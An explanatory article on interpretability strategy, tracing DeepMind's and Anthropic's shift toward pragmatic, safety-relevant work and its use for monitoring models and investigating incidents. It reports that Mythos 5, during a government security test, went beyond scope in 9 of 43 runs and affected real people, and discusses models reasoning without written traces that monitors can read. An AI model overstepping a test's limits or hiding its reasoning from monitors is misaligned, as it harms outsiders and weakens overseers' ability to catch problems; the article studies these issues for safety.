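Several leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on problems directly relevant to whether advanced AI development goes well. It would choose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage over others, and judge progress by experiment.

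Part of the argument for pragmatic interpretability is that a team with a measurable task quickly learns whether its methods work, whereas a team that aims to understand everything may not find out for years. Nanda's colleagues got such feedback earlier in 2025, when ordinary linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That work addressed a practical question about one model before its release, much like the later measurements on Opus 4.6.

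Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the aim of complete understanding the same month. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay written after Cammarata's claims about neurons in October 2026, describes what solving interpretability would allow. Developers could weaken the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, know exactly why a model had misbehaved, and monitor models in use with something like a near-perfect brain scan. The writer accepts that researchers are very far from this and quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

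The case for ambitious interpretability is strongest when auditors want to rule something out, because that requires an explanation with no important gaps. Pragmatic methods can produce many confirmed findings without ever showing that a problem is absent. Pragmatic researchers can reply that partial explanations have already helped repair commercial models, while even small weight-sparse models still lack reliable descriptions for most of their weights.

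A year after the DeepMind announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's previous main focus as understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritizes work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, but now studies model cognition at several levels of abstraction instead of only through its smallest parts.

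One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write out less of their reasoning, monitors will need to inspect their activations directly.

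Interpretability can also help explain misbehaviour after it happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Lindsey argues that interpretability is well suited to such investigations because they often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which part of the situation drove its decision.

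Lossy explanations suit investigations of this kind because the auditors already know that something went wrong and which transcript to examine. Monitoring is harder because it has to cover everything the model does, and natural language autoencoders are too slow for that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that sparse autoencoders or linear probes might need little enough compute to run throughout a model's training, but a monitor built from probes would miss problems that nobody had thought to look for.
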